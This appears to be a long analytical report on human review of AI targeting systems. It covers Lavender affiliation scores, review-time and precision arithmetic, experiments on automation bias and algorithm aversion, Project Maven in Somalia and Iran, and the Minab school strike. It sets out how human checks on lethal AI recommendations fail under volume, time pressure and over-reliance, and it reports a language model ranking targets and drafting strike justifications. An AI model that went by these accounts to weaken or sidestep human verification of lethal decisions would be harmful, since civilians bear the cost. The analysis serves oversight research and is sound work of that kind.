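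Reviewers reportedly checked that a Lavender target was male by listening to a voice on the phone. This check fails because a male voice is no evidence that the man is a fighter. It still meets other conditions for meaningful review, since the voice is evidence from outside the score, 20 seconds is long enough to hear it, and almost anyone can judge it.

An experienced officer with an hour for each name and full authority to refuse still cannot review targets meaningfully if she sees only the name and a score such as 91. She can approve everyone, refuse everyone or choose a stricter number, but each choice only sets another cutoff. More time would not help her without other evidence, such as an informant's file. She would not need to see the phone records behind the score, as long as someone had confirmed that the file was independent of them.

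A commander who sets the cutoff but never sees a case may make the most important decision, since it affects thousands of people. If he has sound estimates of the error rates and thinks hard about them, he is exercising real judgement, and a lawyer could argue that it is an "appropriate" level under the American phrase. But he is judging a list, and he cannot know that one man on it gave his phone to his brother. The duty to verify applies to that man. Reviewers who open single files cannot see from them that the cutoff is too low or that the model flags too many rescue workers. A military therefore needs both kinds of review, and care in setting the cutoff does not make up for poor review of individual files.

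### How long it would take

The table uses the reported peak of 37,000 names to compare the review times that sources have given for Israel's systems. The last column assumes that roughly 300 soldiers, the number The Washington Post reported in the target operation, each spent 12 hours a day only on review. They had other duties, so the real figures would be higher. The one-hour row is an invented middle case.

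| Time per name | Total work | Time needed by 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | About 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About 10 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | About 51 days |

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the entire list in 17 working days. If each name took five hours, the whole operation would need more than seven weeks, and some of the earliest checks would be out of date by then, for example because a man had left the group or lost his phone.

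A military only has to investigate the people on a list whom it is about to attack. If each investigation takes five hours, 300 reviewers working 12 hours a day could complete 720 a day. A force that attacked 100 people a day would need about 42 reviewers. Whether careful review is feasible therefore depends more on the number of attacks than on the length of the list. A commander who wants to attack more people than the reviewers can investigate has to add reviewers, accept shorter reviews or attack fewer people.

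### What review does to precision

Suppose that 90 percent of flags are correct before review. Let *c* be the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch and *r* the share of correct flags that they reject by mistake. Then

precision after review = 0.9(1 − *r*) / [0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.1(1 − *c*)].

The numerator is the share of the original list who are members and pass the review. The denominator adds the non-members who also pass. The table applies the formula to 37,000 names with assumed values of *c* and *r*.

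| Wrong flags caught (*c*) | Correct flags rejected (*r*) | Precision | Members left | Non-members left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% | 33,300 | 3,700 |
| 10% | None | 91% | 33,300 | 3,330 |
| 50% | 10% | 94% | 29,970 | 1,850 |
| 90% | 10% | 99% | 29,970 | 370 |

Going from 90 to 94 percent precision halves the number of civilians on the list, so the differences are larger than the precision figures make them look. The second row matches the earlier example of checking the target's sex.

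Review also has a military drawback, because reviewers mistakenly remove some members from the target list. In the last row, they remove 3,330 non-members and 3,330 members, which is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more harm than a correct one does good. In the row above, they remove the same number of members but only 1,850 non-members, so a wrong strike would have to be at least 1.8 times as bad as a correct one is good. A 90 percent cutoff already implies that it is nine times as bad, and by that ratio the exchange is worthwhile in both rows.

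The two shares in the formula change with the starting precision. Among people added by a lower cutoff, perhaps only 60 percent are members. If reviewers catch half the wrong flags and reject a tenth of the correct ones, 73 percent of the people still flagged are members. If they catch 90 percent of the wrong flags, with the same rate of wrongful rejections, the share rises to 93 percent. The people added last need the most careful review, but lowering the cutoff also gives reviewers more names to check.

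A second reviewer can help, and The Cove's article proposes one for riskier strikes. Suppose each reviewer catches half the wrong flags and rejects a tenth of the correct ones, and either can reject a flag. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75 percent of the wrong flags and reject 19 percent of the correct ones, which raises precision from 90 to about 97 percent. If both read the same phone records, they will probably miss many of the same errors, so the second review would improve precision much less while still doubling the work.

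If reviewers refused names at random, *c* and *r* would be equal, and by the formula precision would stay at 90 percent however many names they refused. The reviewers in the last row refuse 18 percent of all names. Someone with only a log of refusals could not distinguish them from reviewers who refused 18 percent at random. To tell the difference, the military would also have to find out later who the refused people were.

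If reviewers refuse far fewer names than the system gets wrong, they are missing most of its errors. For example, if 10 percent of flagged names are wrong and reviewers refuse only 1 percent, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors, even if every refusal was correct. Applying this test to a real system requires an independent estimate of its precision and a count of refusals. The IDF has not published either figure for Lavender.

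## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

The previous section assumed values for the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch. Experiments can measure how people respond to wrong advice, at least on simple tasks. Several recent experiments have tested military personnel or used simulated decisions to kill.

Most of these experiments look for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can cause an error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a civilian as a target because the software flagged them. It can also cause an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, if software normally warns reviewers that a suspect's phone may have a new owner, a reviewer who sees no warning may not think to check.

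Software can also prevent a commander from seeing some options at all. In the classic case of automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. But according to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), AI can narrow the options long before a commander is aware that a choice has been made.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable. In targeting, this may lead people to let a real fighter go, or to kill civilians whom the machine had correctly identified as civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under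 extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

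Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They could tell by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The pictures in the five easier rounds showed enough to identify the aircraft, while those in the harder rounds hid one of the three features completely.

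Participants gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received advice. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. In fact, they decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or change it.

The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in the harder rounds could not check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the public in 9.0 percent. A statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI gives higher rates, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

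The two sets of figures differ mainly in their denominators. The lower figures appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, about half of which had correct advice that could not mislead anyone. The model used only trials with wrong advice, so its figures are about twice as high.

Even the higher figures understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because they include participants whose first answer was wrong. With only two possible answers, those participants already agreed with the wrong advice. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 11 percent of the cadets' right answers and 35 percent of the public's.

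| How often participants switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Share of trials with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of trials with wrong AI advice and a right first answer (rough calculation) | 11% | 35% |

The paper also reports algorithm aversion of 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures probably overstate how often people reject good advice, because the measure counts every trial in which the advice was correct and the participant did not switch. Many of those participants presumably kept their first answer because it was already right and the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's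 first answer.

The cadets responded more to the description of the adviser's testing than to whether it was a human or a machine. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if an adviser described as well tested really has been. In the experiment, however, the adviser described that way gave no better advice. Lavender's users reportedly received a similar assurance from the early check that found 90 percent of flags correct, and that assurance could have kept influencing them after the cutoff changed.

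### What the cadets had that a reviewer may lack

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not prove that military training protects people from automation bias. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public did, were more likely to study science or engineering, and answered three years later. Neither AI knowledge nor practice scores had a significant effect in the model, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

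The cadets were also students looking at pictures of aircraft, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for the boredom or habit of approval that might develop over weeks of work. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

Participants also judged each aircraft before they saw the AI's advice, so any disagreement warned them that one of the two judgements was wrong. A reviewer who opens a file on a man whom software has already flagged gets no such warning, because she has not yet formed a view of her own. She may also read ambiguous evidence, such as frequent trips between two cities, as support for the flag. The experiment therefore measured how readily people abandon a judgement they have already made, but a reviewer has to form hers after seeing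 the machine's answer.

The cadets could also do the task. A participant who knew the three features could look at the picture and see that the advice was wrong. Members of the public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little basis for rejecting any advice. Reviewers who see only a score and the phone records behind it may be in a similar position, however well trained they are. The harder rounds, where the picture hid a feature, come closest to that situation, but the researchers left them out of their analysis of automation bias.

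### Earlier experiments with the public

The 702 members of the public came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more tended to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

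If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them trust it more without making them better at finding its mistakes. But the study offers little evidence about real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 West Point cadets.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants saw a series of eight images, each shown for about two thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

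The robot's advice was random. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know the advice was random, and they never learned which answers were right. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 participants).

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
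|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted ended up less accurate than chance. A machine that displayed its verdict in a text box changed people's answers in 65.1 percent of disagreements, and a humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive.

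Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise. The task was largely a test of memory, because the image no longer showed the answer when participants had to judge it. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. If you are unsure of your memory and believe that a machine is better at the task, following it makes sense. Participants were wrong to believe that this machine was any good, but nothing in the experiment could correct them.

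Some of the details are more encouraging. Participants were more likely to keep a first answer if they had been confident in it or if it was correct. They were also less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests a reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

### Military samples from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent military study found aversion to AI instead of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real AI decision support system for targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

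*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from a human analyst than when it came from software. More detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writers often assume automation bias without evidence and overlook people's reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He cautions that the finding comes from a single study with clear limitations.

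The result seriously challenges the claim that soldiers automatically defer to AI. But it only compares how people treat recommendations from software and from human analysts, and they can approve too many strikes from both. If officers approved 80 percent of the software's wrong recommendations and 90 percent of the analysts', they would be more sceptical of the software but still catch only a fifth of its errors. Similarly, if better explanations lead people to approve AI recommendations as often as human ones, that is an improvement only if most of the additional approvals are correct.

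*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment that found no clear effect in either direction. Military cadets were asked to imagine operating a remote gun that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated AI software, and others had no labels.

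The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the footage was clear enough to judge without the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent overall, but the labels still had no significant effect.

With only 27 people, the second round could easily have missed a real effect. In one set of clips, the researchers' model estimated the chance of a correct decision at 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, but this 17-point difference was not statistically significant. People can also make serious mistakes without AI. When the stranger in the clear version of that set held an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94 to 32 percent, which means that most cadets would have shot the stranger.

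Other military research measures influence or trust, not the ability to catch errors. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, far longer than the other experiments. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with no correct answer, which set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Almost half changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. No group answered a second time without advice, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

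*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior American officers about AI for strategic decisions. The officers said they trusted systems more when these were precise, had non-lethal purposes, and operated under some human control and international oversight. Officers who value human control may still miss a wrong recommendation at the end of a long shift.

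Together, the experiments suggest that people follow a machine more readily when they have little evidence of their own. Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to rely on and changed their minds most of the time. The West Point cadets could check a picture and rarely followed wrong advice, and the Australian cadets could see the stranger for themselves. But the tasks and participants differed in many other ways, and the Israeli study suggests that fear of killing bystanders can make people cautious even when they cannot easily check the machine. A reviewer of affiliation scores often has little independent evidence but knows that a mistake could kill a family. The experiments do not establish which influence would be stronger.

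### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The advice in the West Point and Holbrook experiments was wrong about half the time. A targeting system that inaccurate would be unlikely to stay in use, but reviewers may rely too heavily on a more accurate one. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of automation research, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

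One reason reviewers may defer to an accurate machine is that most of their objections to it are likely to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer rejects 70 percent of wrong flags but also 30 percent of correct ones. If 90 percent of 1,000 flags are correct, she rejects 340, and 270 of those rejections are mistakes. If 99 percent are correct, she rejects 304, and 297 are mistakes. If she later learns the results in the second case, she will find that the machine was right in almost every disagreement. She may reasonably decide to stop objecting, but she would then also stop catching the few wrong flags.

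Without feedback, she may reach the same conclusion simply because nothing seems to go wrong. The Israeli officer B. told +972 Magazine that staff dropped their fuller checks once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

Psychologists have found a related effect in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. They tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report one. Reviewers could similarly miss a larger share of wrong flags if wrong flags are rare, although reading a file about a man's contacts is a different task from searching an image.

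*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people looking for undersea threats, found that automated cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. As participants tired, their performance with the cues did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. If reviewers react the same way, a military could not rely on their confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

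A more accurate machine can leave fewer civilians on the target list even if it makes the reviewer less careful. Suppose she catches 70 percent of wrong flags when 90 percent of flags are correct, but only 30 percent when 99 percent are correct. Out of 1,000 flags, she would miss 30 wrong ones with the first machine and 7 with the second. The second machine would lose this advantage if the military used it to produce a list about 4.3 times as long.

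The habit becomes more dangerous when an officer lowers the cutoff. If only 60 percent of the next 1,000 names are correct, 400 are wrong. A reviewer who still catches 30 percent of errors lets 280 through, while one who catches 70 percent lets 120 through. Reviewers who learned to trust the strongest matches would have to become more careful while their superiors were demanding more targets, and they might not know that the cutoff had changed.

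Seeing the machine fail can restore some caution. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that ten described over-reliance or related biases, including clinicians sometimes accepting wrong recommendations. It also found cases where clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was still performing as well as expected. A doctor may learn within days that a diagnosis was wrong, but an officer who approves a strike on a civilian may never find out, particularly if the military counts the victim as a militant.

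### The conditions nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested people who review hundreds of affiliation files a day while superiors press them for more targets and nobody tells them which approvals were wrong. Existing studies cover parts of this situation. Holbrook's participants received no feedback but made only 12 decisions each. Tossell and colleagues studied a long working relationship but tested its influence with a single dilemma. The Israeli experiments used a realistic targeting system and military personnel but did not reproduce the workload or pressure that B. described.

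Real reviewers could do worse than the participants in these studies, because fatigue and impatient superiors encourage quick approval. They could also do better, because an analyst who has studied one armed group for years may notice a wrong name or an implausible family connection that a cadet would miss.

A direct test would need files on people whose status investigators had established independently of the score. Researchers would include a realistic share of wrong flags, give only some reviewers a daily quota, and record which wrong flags reviewers caught and which correct ones they rejected. The test would have to run for weeks to show whether the results changed as reviewers grew used to the system. Universities are unlikely to have suitable files, so the test would probably need the cooperation of a military or an intelligence agency.

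## Review at high volume: Project Maven in Somalia and Iran

No experiment has reproduced the workload of people who check hundreds of recommendations a day in a war, but the US military worked at that pace in Iran in 2026. It used Maven, a set of AI tools for finding and listing targets. The public evidence on Maven concerns objects and places, such as vehicles and buildings, and does not show that it scores people on their likely affiliation. Maven is still relevant because its users have to check many recommendations quickly. Their task should also be easier than reviewing affiliation scores, since they can often tell what a building is from a recent photograph.

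### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, pulled out in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main products. One is a set of computer vision models, which learn from images and drone video to detect objects. The other is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that combines the data for its users.

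The platform combines data from drones, satellites, radar and text. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, counts more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The models search the images for objects of interest, and the platform plots possible targets on a map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares it to a "Google Earth for war", with dots that show what is at each spot, its coordinates and whether it is friendly or hostile.

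Military Times reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Staff can move a target into a workflow for commanders to consider, and the software recommends a weapon. According to Lyngaas, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said staff once needed eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand.

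The drafted justifications could affect the legal review, because a lawyer who starts with one reads a conclusion and the reasons for it before she has formed her own view. An analyst who opens a file on a man whom software has already flagged is in a similar position.

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old, and newer models may do much better. Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024, and repeated by Military Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. In 2021, a separate, experimental Air Force system was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence rating was 90 percent. A reviewer who believed that rating would have expected one identification in ten to be wrong, when about three in four were.

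### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Manson reports that the military introduced Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published a study comparing alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The table takes the study's figures from a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds the deaths per strike.

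| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153. With counts that small, chance alone would produce a difference of this size more than a quarter of the time.

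The rise does not show that Maven caused the deaths, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. For most of the Obama administration, the military could target suspected members of the militant group al-Shabaab only if it judged them a threat to the United States. The new directive let it kill anyone it deemed a member, with less coordination between military and intelligence agencies, according to Type Investigations' *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign in Somalia* (2019). The Intercept's article adds that the Trump administration loosened the requirement of near certainty, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without Maven.

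The timing also makes it harder to separate the causes. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Maven could even have made strikes safer even though deaths per strike rose overall. If the new rules had raised deaths per strike by 75 percent and Maven had then cut them by a quarter, they would still have risen by about a third, which is the increase Airwars recorded.

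A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Pentagon may not always know whether AI was involved. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars. Yet *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

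Individual cases from the same years show that errors can arise in very different ways. In April 2018 a US drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, who had caught a ride in a pickup truck. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged the deaths but found that the task force had followed standard procedures. Although the strike falls in the study's "after" period, The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) attributes the mistake to the loosened rules and to human observers who watched live video of everyone entering the truck and took the woman and child for an adult man.

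In Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers going home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but the commander could not tell from that detection whether the men inside were fighters.

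Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson, asked about the Somalia study, called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no figures from the spokesperson and no response from the Pentagon. US Africa Command acknowledges that its strikes have killed six Somali civilians over all its years of operations, while Airwars estimates up to 170 civilian deaths in 103 incidents, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic article that draws on The Guardian.

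### A thousand targets a day

The US war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. By the 32nd day, according to Democracy Now!, the Trump administration put the total at 11,000, or about 350 a day. Manson cautioned that AI was not solely responsible for the first day's figure. But retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, has said Central Command built its system to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more.

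The system can suggest targets much faster than the military strikes them. Manson said that it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Many of those targets are presumably never struck, but someone has to decide which ones should be. A US Army corps reportedly needed 20 staff with Maven in 2022. If 20 people each spent 12 hours a day on these decisions, they would have about 14 minutes for each target at 1,000 a day, and less than three minutes at 5,000.

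A comparison by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, implies a similar pace. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a day off, they spent an average of about five minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he did not say how much checking other people did afterwards.

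Manson also described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them. This is a second-hand account of one soldier's experience, and it does not show how many of the targets were wrong, so he may have been right to accept nearly all of them. But it resembles B.'s description of reviewing names from Lavender, and it fits the experiments on over-reliance.

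The same error rate produces more mistakes on a longer list of targets. Even if 99.9 percent of the targets on a list of 11,000 were correct, the list would contain 11 mistakes, or 110 if 99 percent were correct.

Speed is valuable against targets that move. In one case in Ukraine, US staff identified what they believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. Attacking many buildings before an enemy can respond may also bring a military advantage, but because buildings do not move, planners can check them weeks or years before a war begins.

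### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157, and Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168.

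The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating the school from the rest of the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. CNN's sources said that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that still listed the site as military. In March 2026 former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had fed the old data to Maven.

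Members of Congress wanted to know whether that was the whole explanation. Within two weeks of the strike, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats had written to the Pentagon. The House members asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. By July lawmakers were demanding that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a senator who said she had no reason to believe AI had helped choose targets in the war at all, but needed to "know that for a fact." Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had already said publicly that AI systems were helping his staff process data.

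The fullest account so far appeared in September 2026, when Bloomberg reported what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation had told it anonymously. The Los Angeles Times published the same account. The officials described a series of smaller failures that together led to the strike:

- The main intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
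- The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list preparation that had taken hours in past conflicts.
- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the site.

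Staff had entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

This account mostly supports the former officials who blamed people. The wrong entry was years old, and a slower process using the same database could have led to the same strike. But the officials also reported an over-reliance on AI. If staff assumed that Maven would warn them about old data, they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. Psychologists would call that an error of omission. Palantir's reply does not address it, because software can work as designed while its users misunderstand what it does.

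It is less clear how much the faster list-making contributed. Nobody has shown that staff would have used the saved hours to look at the school, or that they would have noticed it if they had. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, published reports do not show that software chose the school as a target on its own.

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran judged the people involved more harshly, reporting in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding reflects the duty to verify, which probably binds the United States through customary law. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and a strike the same day that killed 22 people in Lamerd were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use,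 faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

### What a reviewer would have needed to see

One recent satellite image would probably have been enough to raise doubts about the target. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media. A reviewer could have recognised the site as a school without any knowledge of AI or access to secret intelligence.

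However, the reviewer would have needed a reason to look. The date when someone last confirmed the site's classification could have given her one, if the target file had shown it prominently. The 2019 analyst's remarks would have been even better, but they were in a separate system from the main database, so more time would have helped only if she had used it to look beyond the file.

That may also explain why several stages of review did not stop the strike. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part. If each of them relied on the classification in the database, their approvals were not independent, and adding another reviewer who did the same would have achieved little. A current image would have given a reviewer evidence from outside the database. The civilian-protection teams used to map civilians around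 a target and estimate how many might be present, which could have led them to such an image. The officials were unsure whether this would have been enough.

Checking 1,000 sites this way would have taken 20 analysts a little over eight hours each, or 167 hours in total, assuming an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a site with a recent image and search for it online. Difficult sites would take longer, but the work takes little effort compared with a major air campaign, and a planned strike on a building allows time for it. Analysts could also have started with the entries that nobody had confirmed for years.

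Software can do some of this searching too. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many. They can compare only the records they have access to, so they would have found the 2019 remarks only if someone had connected the two systems. They could also encourage people to assume that Maven will warn them if something is wrong, an assumption that reportedly contributed to the Minab strike.

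### The Pentagon's position and the September hearing

When asked about AI, the Pentagon has consistently said that humans make every lethal decision. Hegseth told senators this in the spring of 2026. A Pentagon official told CNN that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Cooper has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

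That may well be true of the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, the strike was consistent with the Pentagon's position, which did not protect the school. The person who approved the strike had the authority to refuse it, but apparently did not know the one fact that would have made refusal the obvious choice.

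Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output that came from it. The answer depends on what the commander and his advisers knew about their sources, so an assurance about who made the decision does not settle it.

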